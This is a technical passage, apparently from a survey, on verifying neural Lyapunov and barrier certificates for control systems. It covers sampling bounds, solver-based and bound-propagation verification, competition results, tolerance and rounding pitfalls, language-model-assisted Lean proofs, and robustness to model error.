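With ε = 0.001 and β = one in a million, N is 13,809. If all N states pass, then with 99.9999 per cent confidence, less than 0.1 per cent of states violate the condition. N does not depend on the number of state variables, and the test works for any network because it only evaluates g.

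The confidence level covers only the risk that an unlucky draw missed a violating share of ε or more. It doesn't limit the damage that the remaining violations can do. The car whose brake releases in a narrow band of speeds violates the conditions at less than 0.1 per cent of states, yet it hits the wall whenever it starts above that band. The share also depends on how the tester draws the samples. Testers usually sample uniformly, but a closed loop visits some states far more often than others.

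One can instead draw random starting states and simulate each for T steps. This bounds the share of starts that fail within T steps, so the guarantee again has a time limit. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported a million converging trajectories for their three-dimensional quadrotor. If the starts were independent random draws, then with 95 per cent confidence at most three in a million starts fail to converge within the simulated time.

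The samples must also be new, because training has already fitted the certificate to the states in the training set. If a designer retrains after each failed test, every fresh test adds another chance β of passing a bad candidate.

### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

A finite set of points can prove something about all states if g cannot change too quickly between them. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for g if

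|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Suppose every state in the region lies within distance r of some grid point. If g ≤ −Lr at every grid point, then g ≤ 0 everywhere in the region, because g can rise by at most Lr between a state's nearest grid point and the state itself.

For example, let the region be the square from −1 to 1 on both axes, with L = 10 and g ≤ −0.05 at every grid point. Then r can be at most 0.005. If the grid points are the centres of small squares with side s, the corners of each square are farthest from its centre, at a distance of s/√2, so s can be at most 0.00707. This takes 283 squares per axis, or 80,089 evaluations.

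That is easy for a computer, but the example assumes a good value of L. The usual bound for a network multiplies the norms of its weight matrices and can be far too high. If it is ten times too high, the grid needs a hundred times as many points, and the computation required rises steeply with each further state variable. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) dismiss the approach in *SEEV* as computationally prohibitive for this reason. Estimating L from samples gives a smaller number but makes the result a statistical claim again. The method does not apply to a continuous-time barrier built from ReLU neurons, because the gradient of such a network jumps, so dB/dt jumps too and in general has no Lipschitz constant.

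### Exact encodings

Another approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can represent a ReLU neuron exactly. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, h ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s = 0 or 1.

When s = 1, these inequalities force h = z, and when s = 0 they force h = 0. The solver then maximises g over all states and all settings of the switches s. If the maximum is zero or less, the condition holds everywhere, and otherwise the maximising state is a counterexample. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, or the designer has to approximate them. With 64 neurons there are up to 2⁶⁴ settings. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

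SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers work with logical formulas instead. The designer writes the negation of the required condition, "there is a state in the region with g(x) > 0", and the solver searches for such a state. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the solver Z3 can settle the question either way for polynomial dynamics. Sines and exponentials require dReal, the solver Chang and colleagues use in their training loop, and its answer is conclusive only when it reports that no such state exists.

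These solvers accept almost any formula, but they are slow. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, timed dReal and Z3 on Darboux, a polynomial benchmark with two state variables. With one hidden layer, dReal took 0.4 seconds for 20 neurons and 1.3 seconds for 32, but for 64 it had no answer after three hours. Z3 finished only the smallest network with two hidden layers (ten neurons in each), in 16 seconds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, attribute the poor scaling to the solvers' limited ability to use graphics processors and parallel computation.

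### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

Bound propagation works on boxes of states instead of single points. Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), g = h₁ + h₂ − 2.8.

The true maximum of g over this box is −0.8, so the condition holds, and the task is to prove it. Interval arithmetic is the crudest method. Each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so each output is at most 2, and g ≤ 2 + 2 − 2.8 = 1.2. This bound is too loose to prove the condition. It adds the maximum values of h₁ and h₂, which cannot occur together because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

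Linear bounds keep track of such dependencies. For z between l < 0 and u > 0, the function max(0, z) never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is u(z − l)/(u − l). Here the line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both neurons gives

g ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 − 2.8 = x₁ − 0.8.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound is now 0.2, reached at x₁ = 1. That is much better but still inconclusive, so the next step is to split the box at x₁ = 0.

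- In the right half, both neuron inputs lie between −1 and 2. The line becomes 2(z + 1)/3, so g ≤ 4(x₁ + 1)/3 − 2.8, which is at most −0.13.
- In the left half, they lie between −2 and 1. The line becomes (z + 2)/3, so g ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 − 2.8, which is at most −1.47.

Both bounds are negative, which proves the condition on the whole box. Splitting helped because the lines fit max(0, z) more closely over shorter ranges. In general, the algorithm, called branch-and-bound, keeps splitting the boxes it cannot settle and discards the rest. Unlike a uniform grid, it uses small boxes only where g comes close to zero.

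The program α,β-CROWN does this for large networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the program tunes these α slopes by gradient ascent. The β refers to a technique that includes the constraints from each split when computing the bounds. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

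The same procedure covers the rest of the closed loop. Sines, tanh functions and products also have linear bounds, so the program can bound the dynamics, the controller and the certificate as one function. In continuous time, the program also needs ∇B, so it adds the steps of the chain rule to the computation and bounds those too.

The program accepts only boxes, but the barrier condition applies on the curved set B ≤ 0. Li and colleagues therefore require every state in a surrounding box to satisfy either B(x) > 0 or dB/dt + γB ≤ 0. A small box passes if the bounds prove one of these inequalities throughout it. If the input is still free and enters the dynamics linearly, the best input always lies at a corner of the allowed set, so it is enough to check that at least one corner satisfies the condition at each state.

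A full run begins with a gradient search for counterexamples, since finding one disproves the certificate and ends the run. If the search finds none, the verifier computes bounds once over the whole region, and it starts splitting the region only if those bounds are inconclusive. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. Nobody can tell in advance how many splits a certificate will need. A valid certificate that satisfies its condition with almost no margin can take far longer to verify than one with a larger margin.

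### Barriers with kinks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a polyhedron of states on which B has a constant gradient w, and the gradient jumps where two polyhedra meet. dB/dt may not exist at these boundaries, so the usual condition cannot be applied there. Ren and colleagues point out that some earlier verifiers assumed a value for the derivative of ReLU at zero, which does not rigorously prove invariance.

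The kinks fill no volume, so it might seem safe to ignore them. The 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues has a counterexample with two state variables and an unlimited input u:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂, B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1.

Four ReLU neurons compute this B exactly, and its certified set is a diamond. Keeping B from rising requires u ≤ −5x₂ on the upper right edge and u ≥ 5x₂ − 2x₁ on the upper left edge. Each requirement is easy to satisfy separately, but at the top corner, (0, 1), they become u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5, which no input can meet. At that corner x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the input is, and every trajectory that starts inside the diamond with x₂ above 0.2 leaves it. Random sampling would never find the conflict at the corner, because samples land exactly on a kink with probability zero and a suitable input exists everywhere else.

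An exact check therefore has to deal with every piece of the boundary B = 0 and, when the input is free, with every place where pieces meet. The 2023 method has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into small cubes and use bound propagation to find the cubes in which B could be zero.
2. List the activation patterns that could occur in these cubes, and use linear programs to discard the ones that never meet the boundary.
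3. On each remaining piece, search for a boundary state at which every allowed input makes B rise. Where several pieces meet, check that some input steers the state into one of them without raising B there.

For the Darboux system, the method verified a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 1,150 boundary pieces in about ten minutes. For an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, a problem with three state variables, verifying a network with two layers of 64 neurons took 3.3 hours. For a spacecraft rendezvous problem with six state variables, verification took 89 seconds with three layers of eight neurons. With three layers of 32 neurons, there were 207,405 pieces and verification took 3.9 hours, nearly all of it spent listing the pieces.

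Leaving the input free also avoids rejecting a good barrier because the controller is poor. For one of the aircraft networks, dReal found a state just inside the certified set where the existing controller made B rise at a rate of 1.3. With zero input, B would have fallen slightly. The barrier was valid, and a safety filter would have overridden the controller at that state.

SEEV, the method that Zhang, Gao and colleagues published in 2024, finds the pieces without a grid. It starts on a line between a safe and an unsafe sample, where B must cross zero, and identifies the piece at the crossing. From there it flips one neuron at a time and uses a linear program to test whether the neighbouring piece also meets the boundary. It repeats this until no new pieces turn up. It then tries cheap tests that are sufficient for safety, such as whether zero input already keeps B from rising, and solves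 the exact problem only where those fail. Both methods ran on the same networks in these tests:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | 2023 method | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Aircraft and tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 207 s | 21 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 2 × 8 | 179 s | 10 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 299 s | 60 s |
| Eight-variable benchmark | 8 | 4 × 16 | over 3 h | 22 s |

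The number of boundary pieces matters more for verification than the number of neurons. The Darboux network in the table has 1,024 neurons but 15 boundary pieces, while the aircraft network has 128 neurons and 5,778 pieces. SEEV therefore adds a training penalty that pushes nearby boundary states towards the same activation pattern. For the spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons each, the strongest penalty cut the number of pieces from more than 6,200 to 627 without shrinking the certified set. With two layers of 16 neurons each and no penalty, verification timed out, so Zhang and colleagues could not train a verified network.

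If a continuous controller fixes the input, the corners need no separate check, because the closed-loop velocity f(x) at a corner is the same whichever piece one approaches it from. Checking each piece would therefore reveal a conflict like the one at the top of the diamond. Ren and colleagues prove that, under mild regularity assumptions, the certified set is invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≤ 0 at every boundary state of every piece, including the piece's edges. Only pieces that share a full face with the boundary count, not those that just touch it. If ten pieces meet at a point, this condition needs at most ten checks, whereas the 2023 approach may have to examine up to 1,023 combinations.

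Because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, a violation proves that the candidate is not a barrier function. Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidates on four systems, proving 17 valid and refuting the other seven. The 2023 method could confirm only five, all for the two-variable system, and those results depended on its optimiser having found the true optimum each time.

The times were still long for such small networks. With two state variables, a network with one layer of 32 neurons took four seconds, and one with two layers of 96 took 13 minutes. With three state variables, two layers of 96 took 5.5 hours. For a linear system with four state variables, one layer of 48 took 2.8 hours. With six, one layer of 20 took 5.5 hours, and the method needed 8.6 hours to refute a candidate with two layers of 12. The paper does not compare its method with SEEV, and the two were tested on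 different systems, so these times don't show which is faster.

### The verification competition

Running times from separate papers are hard to compare because the hardware, networks and time limits differ. An annual competition removes most of these differences by running all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

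Two of the benchmarks concern certificates. LSNC-ReLU tests the Lyapunov condition for a neural controller that flies a planar quadrotor with six state variables. A small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's dynamics, which removes the sines and cosines but means that the proofs apply to the approximation. In each of the 80 instances, the verifier must determine whether the condition holds throughout a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The time limit averages under half a minute per instance. The other benchmark, cersyve, has 12 instances from control tasks with two to six state variables. For each one, the verifier must determine whether, over the whole state space, a neural safety certificate excludes the forbidden states and defines a forward-invariant set.

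| Tool | LSNC-ReLU: proved / refuted (of 80) | cersyve: proved / refuted (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 / 12 | 6 / 6 |
| Vibecheck | 68 / 12 | 6 / 6 |
| NeuralSAT | none | 6 / 6 |
| PyRAT | 0 / 8 | 5 / 6 |
| CORA | none | 5 / 6 |
| NNV | 0 / 9 | 1 / 4 |
| SuperSimple | none | 0 / 6 |

α,β-CROWN's developers proposed LSNC-ReLU, so the tool's perfect score there is unsurprising. Vibecheck's perfect score is more informative because a separate team built that tool in two months, largely by having the AI system Claude write the code. The two tools agreed on all 80 instances, so a programming error in one of them is less likely to have produced a false proof.

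SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a gradient search and then bounds each region without dividing it. On cersyve it found all six counterexamples but could not prove any of the six valid certificates, which shows how much proofs depend on splitting regions. PyRAT and NNV had the same imbalance on LSNC-ReLU, where they found most of the counterexamples but proved nothing. Proofs are harder because they must cover every state rather than find a single counterexample.

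### Extracting an invariant set from a failed candidate

A candidate that fails the full check can still satisfy the conditions on a smaller set. With a Lyapunov function, the designer can lower the level ρ and check the conditions only at states where the function is below ρ, which excludes counterexamples at or above that level. If the conditions hold at one level, they also hold at every lower level, so the designer can find the highest workable level by repeatedly halving the search range. Ten runs of the verifier narrow that range about a thousandfold.

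For a barrier function in continuous time, one can try the smaller set B ≤ −c with c > 0. This set is invariant if dB/dt < 0 everywhere on the surface B = −c, even if the inequality fails elsewhere. A level can pass when the levels just above and below it fail, so one has to search for c by scanning rather than bisection. The proof covers all the initial states only if they all have B ≤ −c.

Changing the level does not help the car with the faulty brake. Every surface B = −c crosses the band of speeds from 9.99 to 10 m/s, where the brake is off and B rises. The set has to be cut in another direction, for instance by keeping only the states with B ≤ 0 and v ≤ 9.98. Below 9.99 m/s the controller brakes fully, which keeps B constant and reduces v, so no car leaves this set. The repaired barrier function is

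max(v²/10 − d, v − 9.98).

Li and colleagues give a general version of this cut for Lyapunov functions. The part of a sublevel set that lies inside a box is invariant if V decreases there and the velocity never points outwards on any face of the box that the sublevel set reaches.

When no suitable cut is obvious, an algorithm can find one by deleting cells. It divides the candidate's certified set into small cells and uses bound propagation to compute a box for each cell that contains all the next states from that cell. It deletes every cell whose box extends outside the remaining cells, and repeats this until a pass deletes nothing. Each remaining cell then leads only to other remaining cells or back to itself, so together they form an invariant set.

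For example, a candidate might certify all x from 0 to 1.6 for the system that replaces x with x² at each step. This candidate fails because 1.5 goes to 2.25, which is outside that range. With cells of width 0.2, the first pass deletes the two cells above 1.2 because some of their next states exceed 1.6. The second pass deletes the cell from 1 to 1.2 because its next states reach 1.44, which is in a deleted cell. The third pass deletes nothing. The remaining interval, from 0 to 1, is the largest invariant subset because any x above 1 grows without limit.

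The method can also delete every cell, even when a large invariant set exists. Suppose the cells are 10 cm long and the time step is one millisecond. A car at 20 m/s moves only 2 cm per step, so the box for each cell overlaps both that cell and the next one towards the wall. The deletions start at the wall and spread backwards until no cell with a moving car is left, however good the brakes are. Longer steps avoid this, but they loosen the bounds on where the car ends up, and the proof no longer covers what happens within each step.

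## Tolerances, excluded regions and rounding in the check

A verifier can report success without having proved the exact inequalities. Solvers for nonlinear formulas check them only to within a tolerance, and Lyapunov checks often leave out a small region around the target. Some checks replace sines and cosines with polynomials, and both the solver and the finished controller round numbers. Each change is small, but an error that recurs at every step can add up over unlimited time.

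### Answers that hold up to a tolerance

To check a condition g(x) ≤ 0, the designer asks a solver for a state with g(x) > 0. When the formulas contain sines, no algorithm can answer every such question exactly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore defined a kind of solver that works to a chosen tolerance δ and gives one of two answers:

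- "Unsat" means that no state satisfies the query. This answer is exact, so the condition holds throughout the region.
- "δ-sat" means that some state satisfies a weakened query, here g(x) > −δ.

A δ-sat answer from a solver such as dReal is inconclusive. With δ = 0.001, a state where g = −0.0005 satisfies the weakened query although the condition holds there, but so does a state where g = 0.5, where it fails. Even if the condition holds at the state the solver returns, it may be violated elsewhere, so a designer who accepts the certificate on that basis has not proved it valid.

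Even a violation within the tolerance can matter. If the exact condition is dB/dt ≤ 0 but B rises by up to 0.001 per second, a system that starts with B = −1 can reach B = 0 after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The relaxed barrier condition tolerates small violations better. With a violation of up to δ, dB/dt ≤ −γB + δ, so B stops rising by the time it reaches δ/γ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the system stays in the set B ≤ 0.001, which is safe if every unsafe state has B > 0.001.

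The general fix is to train for a margin, so that g ≤ −δ at every state. Then no state satisfies even the weakened query, and the solver must return "unsat". *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) builds a margin into the certificate with barrier functions that prove robust safety for a chosen size of error in the dynamics. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) gives a complete set of axioms for robust safety, so a symbolic proof exists for every robustly safe system in the class it covers.

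### A hole around the target

A Lyapunov function cannot satisfy its conditions with a margin at the target, because V and dV/dt are both zero there. For the system dx/dt = −x with V = x², dV/dt is −2x², which is within 0.001 of zero whenever |x| is below 0.022. A solver with that tolerance may return δ-sat even when the certificate is valid, so designers usually exclude a small ball around the target before the check.

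*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) documents excluded regions in DynaCertBench, a benchmark that includes 80 systems from earlier work. An example for the tool FOSSIL leaves out a ball of radius 0.01. For an inverted pendulum, the original check covered a disc of radius 4 except for an inner disc of radius 0.4. Such a check alone cannot rule out the pendulum rocking back and forth by 20 degrees forever.

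The check still proves that trajectories starting in a certified sublevel set V ≤ ρ reach the excluded region. Outside that region, dV/dt is at most −c for some c > 0, so these trajectories must enter it within ρ/c seconds, since V would otherwise fall below zero.

The check does not prove how the system behaves inside the hole. For example, the system dx/dt = 0.0025x − x³ passes the check with V = x² and a hole of radius 0.1, because V decreases everywhere outside the hole. But the target, x = 0, is unstable, and a state that starts anywhere else settles at 0.05 or −0.05.

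The state can also leave the hole after entering it. If V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the hole has radius 0.1, a trajectory may enter at (0.1, 0), where V = 0.01, and leave at (0, 0.1), where V = 1. V falls from then on, but V < 1 still allows x₁ to be almost 1, ten times the hole's radius. To guarantee that the system never leaves a certified sublevel set, that set must contain the entire hole. In discrete time, the verifier must also show that no single step leads from the hole to a state outside the set. With these additions, the certificate still proves safety, but not convergence to the target.

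A second certificate near the target can recover convergence. The designer replaces the dynamics there with their linear part, finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for it, and bounds the neglected terms to find a ball where the function also works for the true system. If the hole fits inside a sublevel set of this function that lies within the ball, the first certificate guarantees that the state reaches the hole, and the second guarantees that it then converges to the target. In the unstable example, the linear part is +0.0025x, so this step would reveal the instability. For polynomial systems, an exact solver such as Z3 can sometimes check the whole region without a hole.

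### Polynomials in place of sines

Z3 does not support sines and cosines, so *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with Taylor polynomials when necessary. The proof then applies to the polynomial system.

A Taylor approximation can differ greatly from the true system far from the point of expansion. For the system dx/dt = −sin x, the first-order approximation is dx/dt = −x, and V = x² proves that this converges to 0 from every state. But from x = 4, the true system moves away from 0 and converges to 2π. A higher-order polynomial can make the opposite error. With x − x³/6 in place of sin x, the approximate system moves away from 0 whenever x exceeds 2.45, although the true system converges to 0 from every positive state below π.

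A verifier that replaces sin x with x − x³/6 can account for the error, which is at most |x|⁵/120 in size. If it proves the condition for x − x³/6 + e, for every e within that bound, the proof also covers the true sine. The bound shrinks quickly as x approaches 0, so the error term makes the condition only slightly harder to prove near the target.

### Rounding in the solver

Sum-of-squares programs usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. The polynomial x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)². If rounding turns the 2 into 2.000001, the polynomial is negative along the line x = y except at the origin, and it equals −1 at x = y = 1,000. A designer can avoid this by asking the solver for a margin, rounding its coefficients to fractions and checking the resulting identity exactly. For bound propagation, a designer can instead round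 every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of these relaxations by running five existing tools on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of the tools supported. At least one tool produced a certificate under its own conditions for 19 systems, but only 11 of the 19 passed a recheck under the exact conditions. Four of the others ended in δ-sat, and the remaining four came from a tool that relies on a floating-point sum-of-squares solver. These eight certificates may still be valid, but they are unproven. All four neural certificates that had passed a check by bound propagation also passed the recheck.

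### Rounding in the controller

A proof in exact arithmetic also assumes that the controller computes exactly. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) accounts for rounding and discretisation when designing digital controllers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, do the same for neural controllers and keep a guarantee that has no time limit.

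Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall, and the rule allows any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p. In exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall. But suppose its actual speed is always 1 mm/s higher than the chosen one. A robot that chooses to stand still 2 m from the wall still creeps forward and hits it after about half an hour. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the robot cannot reverse under this rule. If the robot may reverse and speed errors are at most δ, the repaired rule is T(v + δ) ≤ p, which makes the robot back away when it is at the wall.

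Teuber and colleagues describe the general problem as a game between two players, Demon and Angel. Demon chooses the control action. Angel controls the environment and chooses errors in sensing, computation and actuation, up to fixed limits. A rule is robust if Demon can always pick an allowed action that keeps the system safe whatever Angel does. The method starts from a rule that already has a safety proof and uses the invariant set from that proof, so checking one control cycle is enough. A neural network passes if the proved rule allows its output for every state in the invariant set and every permitted error.

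The robot's controller is v = M − 100/(p + 10), with T = 1. With M = 10, the robot's speed at the wall is zero, which leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5, it backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5, and the proof tolerates errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. This tolerance also allows the hardware to use fewer bits and clock cycles. A 32-bit version has a rounding error of about 0.000005 and takes 68 clock cycles, while a version with at most 17 bits stays within the tolerance and takes 30.

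The case studies cover cruise control and an aircraft collision-avoidance system:

| Neural controller | Check in exact arithmetic | Check with errors | Bits needed at uniform precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 s | 1 min | 32 |
| Aircraft, current advice "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 |
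| Aircraft, current advice "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 |

The rule for continuous cruise control had a safety proof but was not robust, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and then verified the existing 256-neuron network with errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command. When the controller picks one of three actions, a tiny error near the boundary between two actions can change which one it picks. The proof therefore has to show that both actions are safe there, and it tolerated errors of only up to 0.01.

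The method must start from a proved rule, and people proved these rules interactively in a theorem prover. The robustness test can also fail for a robust rule if the invariant set from the earlier proof includes states the system never reaches.

### Formulas from a language model, proofs from Lean

Cao and colleagues' system, LLM2Cert, proves the original conditions, which avoids tolerances, excluded regions and Taylor approximations. The language model GPT-5.6 proposes a short formula for the certificate and, if the input is free, another for the controller. A program turns the certificate conditions into statements to prove and tests them on 5,000 sampled states. Statements that pass go to SMT solvers, and a statement counts as proved only if a solver returns "unsat".

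If the solvers fail, the language model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The model may change the proof but not the statement being proved. If Lean rejects the proof, the model gets the error messages and tries again. A separate Lean proof shows that the certificate conditions imply stability or safety.

Cao and colleagues follow one system through the whole process:

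dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀,
dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Each input must stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂², which in the present sign convention becomes B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, with the controller

u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

This leaves four statements to prove:

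1. The inputs stay within their limits. They do, because neither ever exceeds 1/2 in size.
2. B ≤ 0 at every initial state. The largest value there is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.
3. B > 0 at every unsafe state. The nearest unsafe state is 1.83 from the origin, where B is 2.3.
4. dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0, which is the circle of radius 1.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices cannot handle. dReal can, but it requires bounds on the variables, and the problem's state space is the whole plane. The remaining solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds.

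The language model's first two Lean proofs failed because of a wrong lemma name and a syntax error, and the third succeeded. It rewrites the rate at which B falls as

−dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ is between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

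With a margin that wide, dReal could have settled the question too. Both variables lie between −1 and 1 on the circle, so adding these bounds to the query would not have changed its meaning. The margin also allows for rounding errors in the controller. An error of e in each input changes dB/dt by at most 2.83e on the circle, so the barrier remains valid for errors of up to 0.1.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of DynaCertBench's 105 instances, which consist of 80 systems from earlier work, 11 extended versions and 14 new systems. Cao and colleagues also gave the 81 certificates to SMT solvers alone, which finished 58 with a limit of 30 seconds per statement and 59 with 15 minutes. The 22 that remained unresolved were all for systems with non-polynomial dynamics. Lean alone proved 64, but averaged almost ten minutes per certificate, compared with four seconds for the solvers. Most of LLM2Cert's 24 failures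 were timeouts, so they are weak evidence that those systems lack a short certificate.

BarrierBench, the earlier benchmark by Taheri and colleagues, pairs a language model with SMT solvers but not with Lean. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of its 100 systems from a single prompt, and 90 when it was also given solved examples of similar systems and could revise its candidates after failed checks. The same additions raised GPT-4o's total from 17 to 46.

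The 90 per cent on BarrierBench and the 77 per cent on DynaCertBench are not comparable, because Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of BarrierBench's systems and required exact proofs where BarrierBench had allowed Taylor approximations. They dropped 54 systems as too simple, for instance because the controller could cancel every nonlinear term or because the extra state variables did not interact with the rest. LLM2Cert solved eight of the ten systems on which the BarrierBench method had failed.

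A proof from LLM2Cert depends on more than Lean's kernel. SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates, and a bug in a solver could make it accept a false statement.

Cao and colleagues cite early work on checking neural networks in Lean, but their own certificates are all short formulas. The Lean proof for the circle works because B has three terms, and a person can check the argument by hand. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has about 4,400 weights, and its derivative doesn't reduce to a few terms with obvious bounds. LLM2Cert also does not search for a large certified set. In the example, it certified a disc of radius 1, although the nearest unsafe state is 1.83 from the origin. Where a short formula is enough, LLM2Cert gives a stronger proof than a neural certificate checked to a tolerance, but it cannot yet verify an existing large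 neural controller.

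## What happens when the real system differs from the model

A certificate proves that the model is safe, but the real system may differ from it. The car's barrier function, B = v²/10 − d, assumes the brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². Suppose worn pads reduce this to 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, a safety filter that waits as long as the certificate allows starts full braking 40 m from the wall, where B = 0. In the model, B stays at zero and the car stops just as it touches the wall. The real car needs 50 m to stop. For every metre it travels, B rises by 0.2 m. After 40 m its squared speed is still 400 − 2 × 4 × 40 = 80, so it hits the wall at 8.9 m/s.

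A filter with γ = 1 per second starts braking gently at 60 m. If the brakes deliver four-fifths of every command, the car still hits the wall, though less hard, at about 6.5 m/s. A certificate for the real brakes, v²/8 − d, would have required full braking from 50 m and prevented the collision. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in aerial vehicles, where a payload or wind can change the dynamics enough to make a certified controller unsafe.

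### The error term and the margin that covers it

Let the model be dx/dt = f(x, u) and the real system dx/dt = f(x, u) + e, where e is the model's error at that moment. By the chain rule,

true dB/dt = ∇B(x)·f(x, u) + ∇B(x)·e.

The proof bounds only the first term. In the car example, ∇B = (−1, v/5) and e = (0, 1), because the car decelerates by 1 m/s² less than the model predicts. The error term is therefore v/5, which is 4 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and small at walking pace. A model error is harmful only where it pushes the state toward higher B, and most harmful where B is steep.

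If the error never exceeds ε in size, the error term is at most ‖∇B‖ε. The proof then holds for the real system if the model satisfies the stricter condition

∇B(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −γB(x) − ‖∇B(x)‖ε.

In discrete time, a Lipschitz constant L for B replaces the gradient. If the real next state lies within ε of the predicted one, the real next value of B is at most Lε above the predicted value. The induction therefore works again if B(F(x)) ≤ −Lε whenever B(x) ≤ 0. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, use this margin in a safety filter. A simple form of their condition is

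B(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − γ)B(x) − Lε, with 0 < γ < 1.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) replaces Lε with a margin c that can change from step to step. The margin is large enough at a step if the model error raises the next value of B by at most c.

A single Lipschitz constant can make the margin much larger than necessary. For the car with steps of 0.1 seconds and speeds up to 20 m/s, the margin Lε is 0.41 m. That is close to the actual error at 20 m/s, where B rises by 0.40 m in one step of full braking. At 1 m/s, B rises by less than 0.02 m, but the margin is still 0.41 m.

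Adding a margin to the filter's formula also doesn't guarantee that some input can satisfy it. Suppose the filter uses the old barrier with γ = 1 and the exact error term v/5 as the margin, and the car is doing 20 m/s at 44 m from the wall. Then B = −4 and the margin is 4, so the modelled rate of change of B may be at most 4 − 4 = 0, which full braking achieves. But the real car needs 50 m to stop. A moment later no input satisfies the condition, and the car hits the wall at 6.9 m/s. The designer has to verify the whole certified set again with the margin included, which for this car requires a different B.

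### When the filter has no margin

Without a margin, a weaker guarantee can survive. If the error term is at most δ, a filter that enforces the ordinary condition on the model achieves

dB/dt ≤ −γB + δ

on the real system. As with violations within a solver's tolerance, the set B ≤ δ/γ is then forward-invariant. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) named this property input-to-state safety. The system stays in a set that is larger than the certified one, and the set grows with the disturbance.

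This guarantee helps only if the larger set contains no unsafe state. The inequality must also hold throughout the larger set, including where B > 0. The car meets neither condition. With δ = 4 and γ = 1, the larger set includes states from which the car will overrun the wall by up to 4 m, and once B is positive, no available braking can satisfy the inequality.

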